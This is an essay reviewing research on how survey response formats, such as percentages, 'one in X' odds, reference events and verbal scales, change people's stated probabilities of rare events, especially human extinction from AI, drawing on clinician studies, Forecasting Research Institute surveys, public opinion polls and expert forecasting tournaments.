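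Even comparing answers with the true probabilities can miss errors about very rare events. Haase and colleagues measured accuracy by the root mean square deviation, which is the square root of the average squared gap between answer and truth. By this measure, answering 1% for a one-in-a-million event, an error of about one percentage point, is more accurate than answering 44% for an event with a 50% chance, an error of six points, even though the 1% answer is 10,000 times the true probability. This may partly explain why people in the study did worse on moderate probabilities than on low ones.

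### Forensic clinicians

The response scale affects even people with experience of judging risk. Paul Slovic and John Monahan showed this in 1995 with hypothetical cases, and they repeated the result in 2000 with Donald MacGregor, using summaries of real cases. In the later experiments, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read about patients hospitalized with a mental disorder and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving. Clinicians whose scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities gave lower estimates for the same patients.

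The effect persisted when Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor taught clinicians how to make such judgements, and when clinicians answered in counts, such as 10 out of 100 similar patients, instead of percentages.

Clinicians may read the values on a form as a hint about which answers are normal. If most of the options are below 10%, then 40% looks extreme. This inference would be reasonable if the form's designer knew how often such patients become violent, but here the experimenters had just made two versions. A court or hospital that received only the finished estimate could not tell how much the form had influenced it.

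These results don't show which scale was more accurate. A single patient either harms someone or doesn't, so testing accuracy would require following many patients and comparing the number who became violent with the estimates on each scale. Violence after discharge was also far more likely than extinction is by some people's estimates. But the clinicians were judging the kind of case they see at work, and their results suggest that scale effects aren't only a problem among people who know little about the subject.

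### Reading "one in X" and answering in it

"One in X" affects people differently when they read it than when they have to supply the X. Presenting a risk this way makes it seem larger. In *“1-in-X” bias*, Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018) ran five experiments with a total of 975 online workers, who imagined travelling to four countries and read the chance of catching a disease in each. For malaria in Kenya, half read "1 in 13" and the other half read "7 in 91", which is the same chance. They were then told to judge the risk by intuition instead of calculating.

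In one experiment, people answered on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", and the one-in-X version raised their ratings by 0.63 standard deviations. In the other four experiments, which used numbered scales, the effect was 0.19 standard deviations. It was in the same direction in all four but statistically significant in just one, though it was significant when Sirota and colleagues combined the four. People who read "one in X" were also slightly more inclined to cancel their trip.

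On the numbered scales, people overestimated the risk by 6.0 percentage points when they read it as "one in X" and by 3.5 points when they read the other version. The four true risks averaged about 14%, so the average estimates were about 20% and 18%. More numerate people overestimated less in both versions, but the wording affected them as much as it affected less numerate people.

An older finding, ratio bias, seems to contradict this. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, note that people see a risk of 1 in 20 as smaller than one of 10 in 200. The less numerate people who preferred nine coloured jellybeans in 100 to one in 10 made a similar error. Sirota and colleagues point out that ratio bias usually appears when people compare two ratios side by side, while the one-in-X effect appears when they judge one ratio by itself.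 People who see both ratios can easily notice which has the larger numerator.

People tend to give lower probabilities when they answer in the form "one in X". This is consistent with the presentation effect. If "1 in 13" seems larger to people than it is, they need a bigger X, and so a lower probability, to express a given sense of danger. The clinicians showed a similar pattern with counts. They gave lower estimates when they answered in counts than in percentages, but they considered a patient more dangerous when the same likelihood was presented as a count.

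However, the presentation effect raised perceived risks by only about a seventh, far too little to explain the largest differences between answer formats. In the public survey that Karger described, the median chance of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000 with a different answer format, although that question also showed people reference events, meaning other rare events with known probabilities.

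A more likely reason is that the two formats make different answers easy to give. Few people think of going below 1% when they answer in per cent, but for "one in X" they can just as easily write a thousand, a million or a billion, even though each step makes the stated risk a thousand times smaller. The "one in X" format lets people who think the risk is one in a million say so, but it also lets people write "a million" when they only mean "very unlikely", the way others use "fifty-fifty".

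People can also get the direction wrong, because a larger X means a smaller chance. Schneider and colleagues warn that readers may think a 1 in 700 chance is larger than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is bigger than 500. Respondents who make the same mistake when answering would give their lowest probabilities to the events they consider most likely. This could be one reason the format did so badly in the original test of the magnifier scale, which relied on the order of people's answers. Asking respondents to rank the dangers as well would help a pollster find such mistakes.

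### The search for a more accurate format

None of these experiments establishes which scale is best for chances far below 1%. In the 2024 interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger called the lack of evidence "a gaping hole in research". To help fill it, Pavel Atanasov, who collaborates with the Forecasting Research Institute, was leading a large experiment on how people forecast events with low and middling probabilities. Early results suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others.

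Karger didn't know whether this finding would hold up, because the team had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people. He didn't say which formats had done better or by how much, and the team doesn't appear to have published the results. For now, the experiment is a reason to think that the format can affect accuracy, but it doesn't show which format a pollster should choose.

The method is promising because the answers can be checked. Karger gave the example of asking people for the chance that someone will die from lightning or a falling fridge. Respondents don't know these figures, but researchers know them roughly. Researchers can therefore assign people to different response formats at random and see which format produces the most accurate answers.

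A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, had proposed testing whether top forecasters' judgements of tiny probabilities contradict one another, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. (The XPT is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the institute collected forecasts of catastrophes in 2022.) They also suggested telling people the chance of a known event, such as being struck by lightning, and asking whether the risk in question is higher or lower. In a comment on the post, Stan Pinsent suggested having people first pick a tenfold range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down.

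Both suggestions spare people from inventing a very small number, but they also display numbers that could influence the answer. When Karger's team removed the lowest of the reference events they had been showing to members of the public, several people chose the lowest number that remained. These people may well have had a belief, such as "as unlikely as anything on your list", but the researchers' choice of list determined the probability they stated.

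An experiment could separate better judgement from this kind of copying by including events with known rates across the whole range, some rarer than anything on the list and some much more common. If a format helps people judge, their answers should spread out to match the true rates, and estimates for common events shouldn't fall along with the rest. If it only supplies numbers to copy, estimates for rare events should bunch together at the bottom of the list and shift whenever the list changes. Researchers would also have to score errors as ratios, because almost any small answer about a rare event looks accurate in percentage points.

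Rodriguez asked Karger whether a format that works for lightning would also work for a danger like nuclear war. He saw a parallel, because she had known neither the death rate from lightning nor the chance of extinction from AI, and in both cases had to turn a vague impression into a number. He also saw a difference, because researchers can look up the base rate for lightning deaths. People can also estimate deaths from unfamiliar causes by comparing them with similar ones, as Rodriguez did when she used lightning to estimate deaths from stings. It is much less obvious which known event resembles human extinction, so a format that helps people mainly by giving them a good comparison might not help with that question.

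## The extinction question asked in percentages and as one in X

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people to give the probability of human extinction both as a percentage and as "one in X". It ran this survey alongside the XPT, its 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters (people who had been highly accurate in short-range forecasting tournaments). The 912 respondents were college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. The institute recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys.

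When asked for percentages, they gave median answers of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lay between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said he first wondered what the institute had gained by asking the specialists if random people on the internet gave much the same numbers.

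The institute then surveyed the same sample again with a different form. It showed people ten reference events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as one in X | Ratio |
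|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The typical respondent first thought extinction about as likely as rolling a particular number on a 20-sided die, and later thought it less likely than a random baby growing up to be president.

The ratio between the two risks hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Whatever lowered the answers seems to have lowered both by about the same factor, though ratios of medians don't show that each person kept the two risks in proportion. Similarly, Fischhoff and MacGregor's groups agreed on which maladies were deadlier but gave very different death rates.

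Two other survey questions bear on the same belief without asking for a probability. In a post written with the institute, Bridget Williams reports that the public's median prediction for the year of human extinction was 2500, and that the median for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion. If people meant that extinction is as likely as not by 2500, and the risk is the same every year, the chance by 2100 would be about 11%. With the same assumption of constant risk, a 5% chance by 2100 would make extinction as likely as not by around the year 3100, while a chance of 1 in 15 million would take some 800 million years to reach that point.

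The predicted year therefore fits the percentages far better than the one-in-X answers, but it may not be any more reliable. At the current rate of roughly 130 million births a year, another 9 billion people will have been born by the early 2090s, four centuries before the predicted extinction. A reader of Williams's post suspected that people had imagined a scenario or two and named a year without thinking about probabilities. Someone could also expect very little risk this century and a lot later. Still, it is hard to find one belief that would produce all of these medians, and many respondents probably had no settled belief.

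### Choosing the lowest number on offer

People may have taken their numbers from the list of reference events. After the institute cut the lowest of these events, several respondents chose the lowest number left. Karger gave neither a count nor a new median, so we don't know how common this was.

An answer like that expresses a verbal judgement, "as unlikely as your scale allows", as a number. The same opinion produces an answer of 1 in 10 million if the list ends with the newborn president, but 1 in 300,000, which is 33 times as high, if it ends with lightning.

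Unlike people who answer fifty-fifty, someone who picks the bottom of the list has at least said that the risk is very small, and only the exact figure is meaningless. Karger wasn't sure whether these people were badly miscalibrated or just trying to say "very low".

Copying from the list doesn't fully explain the original medians, because 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million are both lower than the chance of a newborn becoming president. If that was the rarest event on the list, at least half of the respondents gave a probability lower than any on it. They could have written 1 in a billion or 1 in a trillion, but the medians were only 1.5 and 3 times lower than the president figure. This is roughly what one would expect if people thought "even less likely than that" and picked a somewhat bigger number.

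### Why the answers fell

Psychologists use the term "anchoring" when a number people have just seen pulls their next estimate toward it. Ten examples, some of them extremely rare events, could strongly influence people's answers in this way. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* expected the examples to matter more than the switch from percentages to odds, and offered a small bet on it.

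A critic in the same discussion thought the format would have a large effect even with hardly any examples, because people mostly see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery, while the percentages they see are usually between 5% and 95%, such as a party's chance of winning an election. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" would then write a small percentage when asked for a percentage and one in several million when asked for odds. On this view, the percentage answers are also anchored to a range, from 1% to 99%.

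The critic added that 0.1% feels like a low estimate and 1 in 1,000 like a high one, though they are the same. Sirota and colleagues' experiments support this, but the difference they found was only about a seventh. Another result from the survey is evidence against the idea that percentages keep people above 1%. The median percentage given for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%, so half of the respondents gave that or less. Some presumably wrote 0, which takes no skill with decimals, but the percentage form still didn't stop them from giving a tiny number when they thought the event was practically impossible.

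Karger leans towards a more favourable explanation, that the examples corrected a real misunderstanding. He thinks that most people have no feel for numbers like one in a million, because little on a normal day is that rare, and that examples from across the whole scale would help them. He presented this as a hunch he wanted to test. If he is right, many people already believed that extinction was very unlikely, and they learned from the list how small a number would express that belief.

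One later finding fits his view. When the institute scored the public's short-range forecasts, people who had forecast better tended to have given lower probabilities of extinction. This is what one would expect if high answers come partly from trouble with probabilities, though better forecasters may also hold different beliefs about the world. The people who chose the lowest number on a shortened list fit his view less well, because someone who had learned what 1 in 10 million means, and believed it, should have asked for a smaller number than the list offered.

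These explanations are compatible, and earlier experiments give a rough idea of how much the format could lower estimates without a list of examples. For car accidents, Fischhoff and MacGregor's respondents gave death rates about 200 times lower when they answered in survivors per death than in deaths per 100,000. The magnifier scale lowered estimates for sextuplets a thousandfold. If the format had as large an effect here, it would account for two or three of the nearly six orders of magnitude, and the examples would have to account for most of the rest. This is only a guess, because those studies asked about events people know something about, and the format may lower answers about extinction more.

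### A design that could separate the causes

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the two surveys can't show which change lowered the answers. Everyone also gave a percentage first. When respondents then got the question again with a list of rare events, they may have taken this as a hint that their first answer was too high. But people often try to stay consistent with their earlier answers, so the difference might have been even larger between two separate groups.

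A better experiment would randomly assign each person to one of four versions. The table shows what each explanation predicts if no other applies.

| Version | If the examples lower the answers | If the format lowers them |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, no examples | High | High |
| Percentages, with rare examples | Low | High |
| One in X, no examples | High | Low |
| One in X, with rare examples | Low | Low |

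The institute used only the versions in the top and bottom rows, where the predictions are the same. The two middle rows are more informative. For the second, the researchers would have to write the examples as percentages, with 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for a newborn becoming president.

A reader of the announcement proposed a shorter test. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events. The other would answer as one in X after seeing only fairly common ones, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6), two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday (1 in 9) or dying in a car accident at some point in life (1 in 100). If the examples matter most, the first group should give lower answers, and if the format matters most, the second group should. But two equally strong effects would cancel out and look like no effect, a problem the full set of four versions avoids.

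The experiment wouldn't need many people, because the effect is so large. Suppose the logarithms of the answers to each version follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, which is a very wide spread. Even then, 200 people per version would be enough to estimate each median to within about half an order of magnitude either way.

Even this design couldn't distinguish anchoring from the correction of a misunderstanding, since the examples would produce the effect under either explanation. To tell the two apart, researchers would also have to vary where the list ends and include questions with known answers.

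### Whether experts would move as much

An employee of the institute said in a personal comment on the announcement that the size of the effect had surprised the team. But the employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities than the educated public.

The critic agreed that both groups' answers would probably move by less than six orders of magnitude, but replied that they could still move a great deal. The superforecasters' answers might fall by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. For extinction from AI, that would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% into about 1 in 330,000. Both figures would be tiny, and the eightfold gap between the groups would disappear.

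In one of Gurmankin and colleagues' studies, the scale made no difference to students who had just read figures about the risks. Some XPT experts also started from a figure. Karger recalled that they based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10%. An expert who has adopted that figure can write "1 in 10" as easily as "10%". But a superforecaster objected that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and an expert who gave the same answer in every format could have settled on the number without good grounds for it.

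However, Slovic and his colleagues found that the scale influenced even forensic clinicians, who had more experience to go on than anyone has for extinction.

The employee's argument also applies better to people who spent months in a tournament than to those who answer a general survey. The research group AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 AI researchers in its 2023 survey about the future of the technology. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that someone who says 5% may mean something more like 0.01% or 0.000001%. It also reports that researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as the whole sample, 5% for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't produce the result by answering in greater numbers. But it also means that many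 answers came from people without a considered view, whom the question's format is most likely to influence. Four versions of the question gave medians of 5% or 10%, but all of them asked for percentages, so their agreement doesn't show whether the format matters.

The critic wondered whether a widely quoted 2% from AI experts might have been 1 in 50,000 if the question had been asked on a different form. This question matters more now that such percentages have reached a wider audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026 after millions of people learned that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

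Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't tried the second form on experts or superforecasters but might. As of December 2026, neither such a test nor a repeat with another sample of the public appears to have been published.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys repeatedly about AI, may provide some evidence about experts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) criticizes a question on how fast AI will progress by 2030, and cites the 750,000-fold change as proof that wording can greatly bias answers. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that this confuses the special difficulty of eliciting very low probabilities with the effects of phrasing in general.

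That distinction is reasonable. The experts' average forecast for the fastest of the three scenarios was 23%, and there is no reason to think that a different form would turn such a figure into one in several million. But the distinction doesn't justify using percentages for extinction, where very low probabilities are the issue. The LEAP author said the panel includes tests of both phrasing and the way experts give their answers, with results to follow, but didn't say whether any of them involve chances as small as one in a million.

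## What polls of the public on AI catastrophe show

The public survey that accompanied the XPT covered only college graduates. In June 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities recruited 2,407 American adults online and adjusted the results to represent the whole adult population. Respondents estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated a median of 15% and a mean of 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance.

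These figures limit how the other answers can be spread. The lower half of the answers lies between 0 and 15%, and about a quarter of that half are zeros, so it averages 11% at most. For the overall mean to reach 26%, the upper half must average between 41% and 52%. A large cluster at 50% would produce such an average, but so would answers spread evenly from 15% to 85%. Rethink Priorities described "a long tail of people giving higher ratings" without saying how many of them chose exactly 50%.

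Fifty-fifty answers can't account for most of the mean. Even if a fifth of the sample said 50% because they had no idea, leaving them out would only lower the mean from 26% to 20%. The median would fall to the current 40th percentile, which is below 15%.

Some of the other high answers may come from people who consider extinction unlikely. Two months before the June poll, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), another Rethink Priorities poll, offered answers in words instead of numbers. Only 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. In June, half gave a probability of 15% or more by 2100. Unless the longer period made a big difference, over a quarter of the population would write 15% or more for something they consider slightly likely at best. Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist, also said 15%, which was the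 median answer in June.

### Polls about extinction in general

People gave high probabilities of human extinction well before AI became a common worry. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports a survey of 2,073 people in four countries at the start of 2013. The survey asked how likely it was that humans would be "wiped out in the next 100 years". The average answer was about 25%, and 24% of people put the chance at 50% or more. That share ranged from 19% in the UK to 30% in the US.

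The 11-step response scale had few options for small probabilities. The lowest step, "no chance, almost no chance", stood for 1 in 100, and the next, "very slight possibility", stood for 1 in 10, so someone who thought the chance was 3% had no suitable option. "Slight possibility" stood for 2 in 10, so a respondent who read only the words could easily state a probability of 20%.

The labels are a poorer explanation for the answers of 50% or more, because anyone who chose 5 in 10 was also agreeing that extinction was a "fairly good possibility". About 58% of the people who gave these answers agreed that "we are facing a final conflict between good and evil in the world", compared with 29% of everyone else. Both groups were about equally likely to agree that people need to transform their worldview and way of life, so the first group wasn't simply agreeing with every statement. Randle and Eckersley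 suspect that the answers express a general fear about the future and not a considered assessment of the risk, which would make them poor estimates but still evidence of that fear.

A set of studies by Spencer Greenberg in 2017 shows how unstable a median can be. He asked online workers how likely extinction was within 50 years and offered 18 possible answers, six of them below 1%. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an account of a 2018 follow-up, reports that two samples of more than 200 people gave median answers of 1% and 0.00001% to an identically worded question. This could happen if about half of each sample chose a tiny number and the rest chose 1% or more, because a few extra people on either side would then move the median by several orders of magnitude. The means across Greenberg's studies ranged only from 11% to 18%.

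The follow-up, by an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked 395 Americans to type in a percentage for three periods.

| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Share answering 0 | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Share between 0 and 1% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Share answering 1% | 19% | 12% | 9% |
| Share answering 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |
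| Median confidence (0 to 100) | 80 | 65 | 57 |

Very few people typed a number between 0 and 1%, although the poll allowed it. Many of those who typed 0 or 1% may have had a nonzero chance below 1% in mind. On the 100-year question, the 13% of people who answered 50% or more contributed at least 6.5 percentage points to the mean of 16%. They affected the median much less, and it would stay above 1% without them.

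The medians for the three periods are fairly consistent. A constant risk of 5% per century would mean about 2.5% over 50 years and 23% over 500. But everyone answered all three questions, so people may have adjusted their later answers to fit the earlier ones. Asking about humans "going extinct" or "being wiped out" made no significant difference to the answers.

People also rated their confidence, from "I have no idea" to "I am totally sure", and the most common rating for every period was 100. This is evidence against most of them guessing, but 49 people volunteered in the comments that they rarely or never think about human extinction. One reader of the study pointed out that someone who agrees with an expert's estimate of one in a million could type 1% to mean "very unlikely" and be completely confident that extinction is that unlikely. Asking people how confident they are can therefore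 reveal some guesses, but not this kind of reporting error.

### How often people think of AI unprompted

Most people in these polls may not have considered AI as a cause of extinction until the pollster asked about it. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimate that 9% of the British public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics.

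When YouGov offered a list of causes in 2023, 17% of respondents chose AI, nearly double its share in the open-ended survey. AI's share was higher even though people seem to have picked only about two items each from the list, while almost everyone in the open-ended survey named three. Climate change had a smaller share on the list, at 38%, than in the open-ended survey. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find AI plausible once someone mentions it, or that they may think of it themselves but worry about looking silly.

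Someone who didn't name AI could still put a 10% chance on extinction from AI and think three other causes more likely. But the result suggests that in 2024 many people would have had to form a view on the spot if a pollster had asked for a percentage. Such a view is likely to depend on the wording and the response scale. YouGov found that just mentioning a cause can raise concern. In one of its American polls, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI causing it. That makes no sense as a judgement of probability, because extinction from AI is only one way for humanity to end.

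The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise awareness of these dangers, has put a similar open question to about 300 Americans at a time. The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share reached 34% in a later survey. With samples of that size, the latest rise is probably real. Someone who gives a probability today is therefore more likely than a respondent in 2023 to have already thought about the subject, though most people still don't name AI.

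The Existential Risk Observatory also tried asking people for probabilities and came to distrust the answers. It reports that many people "would just give a number (sometimes high)" even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk at all. It doesn't say how many did this, but it did directly observe people stating high probabilities without a matching belief. The trends from this method and its other one were usually similar.

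### Likelihood in words, 2025 and 2026

Recent national polls have mostly offered people categories such as "somewhat likely". *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey for Yahoo News, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents one by the magazine The Argument. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) and *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) both cover Politico's poll. The Australian figure comes from *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (Roy Morgan, 2025).

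| Poll | Sample | Statement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Morgan, 2–4 October 2025 | 3,543 Australian adults | AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years | 25% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
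| Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 US adults | There is at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |

Differences in wording are a more likely explanation than changes in opinion for much of the variation between these polls. If they all measured one belief, American fear of AI would have halved in the seven months after October 2025 and then more than doubled by September. "Somewhat likely" is easier to agree to than "likely", and a "moderate chance" of the end of humanity might mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. Opinion probably changed too, since Politico's poll came just after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives".

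The Yahoo survey also suggests that many people call any reasonable-sounding statement likely. Of its respondents, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, while Android Central reports that 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must have said both. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, because people can lose control of something less intelligent than they are, but few respondents who said both can have had a worked-out view of the future.

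Answers to questions about concern are even harder to convert into probabilities. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Elsey and Moss noted in 2023 that someone who says they are concerned may mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious. In The Argument's poll, a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't rank AI among their two most important issues.

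Polls that use words rule out one source of error, because respondents don't have to handle decimals. In Politico's poll, 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out. They can't have meant one in a thousand and misplaced a decimal point, but some may have been expressing alarm, or agreeing that AI "could" do it without thinking that it will.

### When "don't know" is an option

In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate chance, 22% said the risk was very small or nonexistent, and the remaining 15% chose neither, presumably because they didn't know. Among people who gave a view, 74% saw at least a moderate chance. If the poll had forced the other 15% to choose and they had all chosen "moderate", the headline figure would have been 78%.

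Other polls have found similar or larger shares of unsure respondents. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, such as developing weapons or blackmail, and 20% were unsure, even though this is a much easier question than the probability of extinction. In a British poll reported by YouGov, 27% were unsure when humans would go extinct and 23% said never.

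A survey that asks for a percentage and doesn't offer "don't know" will get either a number or no answer from people who have no view. If 15% to 27% of a sample have no view and all of them type 50, they contribute 7.5 to 13.5 percentage points to the mean. This is an upper limit, since some would type 0, 1 or 10 instead. Offering "don't know" wouldn't stop everyone without a view from giving a number, as the Health and Retirement Study showed.

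None of these polls appears to have offered "don't know" to a random half of its sample, which would show directly how the option changes the median. Pollsters could also help by publishing how many people answered exactly 50%, which would take almost no extra work.

### Education and numeracy

If low numeracy were the main reason for high answers, more educated people should give at least slightly lower ones. Randle and Eckersley found no significant difference by education in how likely people thought extinction was. In Britain, Elsey and Moss found no clear relationship between education and naming AI. People who claim to know more about AI are, if anything, more worried. In a late 2024 YouGov poll reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI.

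None of these polls appears to have measured numeracy, so education has to serve as a proxy. Suppose numeracy has a correlation of −0.2 with the stated probability of extinction, which is within the range found in the health studies, and a correlation of 0.4 with education. If education had no other influence, its correlation with the stated probability would be only −0.08, though a sample of 2,073 people would probably still be large enough to detect it. Randle and Eckersley's result is therefore modest evidence against a strong effect of numeracy. But, as with breast cancer, educated people may have heard more about the danger, which would hide the effect.

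### An educated audience with high answers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed an audience that was probably much more numerate than the general public. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarized the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Soares was therefore studying people he had also been trying to persuade.

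The analysis covers the 89 people who answered the same questions before and after the event. They gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power by choosing one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The reported rise from 50% to 70% uses the midpoints of these ranges, which makes the change look larger than it was. Most people chose the same range both times (54 of the 89), while 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

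The Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. Someone who gives 70% on that assumption might give 10% if governments step in. If they think the two cases are equally likely, their overall estimate is 40%. The Harvard median therefore isn't comparable with the 15% that Rethink Priorities found by asking an unconditional question about extinction alone. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also used a condition, and found that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards".

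The ranges may also have affected the answers. The lowest was "under 5%", so a person who thought the chance was one in a million had to choose the same option as someone who thought it was 4%. The middle option was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip", which is the natural choice for anyone who wants to say "fifty-fifty". Before the talk, people's average confidence was 2.72 on a scale from 1 (a pure guess) to 5 (complete certainty), and only 17% were very or completely confident. Some answers in the middle range probably meant "I don't know". But that can't explain why the median was above the middle range after the talk, when average confidence had risen to 3.02.

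Trouble with small numbers is also a poor explanation for these answers. Every range had a verbal label, so people who thought a catastrophe very unlikely could choose the option with that label. More than half of the 89 were in academia or worked in a scientific field outside it, and the 25 in academia gave much the same answers as everyone else. Numeracy doesn't change in an hour, so it can't be why people raised their estimates. They may have found the arguments convincing, or felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. People who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most, with 9 of the 15 choosing a higher range and none a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down.

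The Harvard results therefore show that educated people can give very high probabilities without making a numerical mistake. They don't show how much numeracy matters among the public, because people who thought the danger negligible had little reason to attend an event about a book with that title. If those people were also more numerate, their absence could hide a real link between numeracy and stated probabilities. Adding a short numeracy test to the survey wouldn't have fixed this, and with only 89 people it could easily have missed a correlation of −0.2.

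## What surveys of experts and forecasters show

Specialists and experienced forecasters are less likely than the public to misplace a decimal point. If their answers still depend on how the question is worded or cluster at round numbers, low numeracy can't be the only source of reporting error.

### Two groups of experts on bird flu

In the fall of 2005, many health officials feared that H5N1, a bird flu virus, would start to spread easily among people. The epidemiologist Larry Brilliant called a meeting of public health experts, who could assess the threat, and technology experts, who could work out how to keep society running in a pandemic. Before the meeting, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff, Brilliant and Caruso asked both groups for the probability that the virus would become "an efficient human-to-human transmitter" within three years. Fischhoff reports in *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues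 in Science and Technology) that most of the public health experts said around 10%, and a minority gave higher figures. The technology experts, whom he calls "as smart a lay audience as one could imagine", gave higher probabilities.

Trouble with numbers is unlikely to explain the technology experts' answers, since 10% is an easy figure to understand and write. Fischhoff thinks they had probably seen how concerned the public health experts were and assumed those experts considered a pandemic likely. But the survey's respondents expected the virus to kill about 15% of the people it infected, so a 10% chance of efficient spread was enough to justify the concern.

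If Fischhoff is right, the technology experts believed the numbers they gave. They misjudged what the specialists thought, and a better response scale would not have corrected that. Members of the public who hear AI researchers sound alarmed could make the same inference.

The pandemic didn't occur, which is only modest evidence for the lower answers. Someone who said 10% had given a 90% chance of no pandemic, while someone who said 70%, a figure Fischhoff uses as an example, had given a 30% chance. The outcome therefore favours the 10% forecast by three to one.

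Asking for words instead of numbers could have hidden the disagreement. Fischhoff recalls a 1951 intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The officials who had agreed on this phrase later gave the odds they had meant, which ranged from 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) up to 4 to 1 (an 80% chance).

### Experts and superforecasters in the XPT

The XPT's 169 participants had much more time than survey respondents do. From June to October 2022, they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and discussed them in teams. The table gives median forecasts, where a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts in the first four rows are AI specialists, and those in the last two include specialists in other risks. The last column gives the distance of the experts' median from 50%, in log odds, as a percentage of the superforecasters'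 distance.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio | Experts' log odds relative to superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 62% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 55% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 62% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 | 52% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 | 60% |
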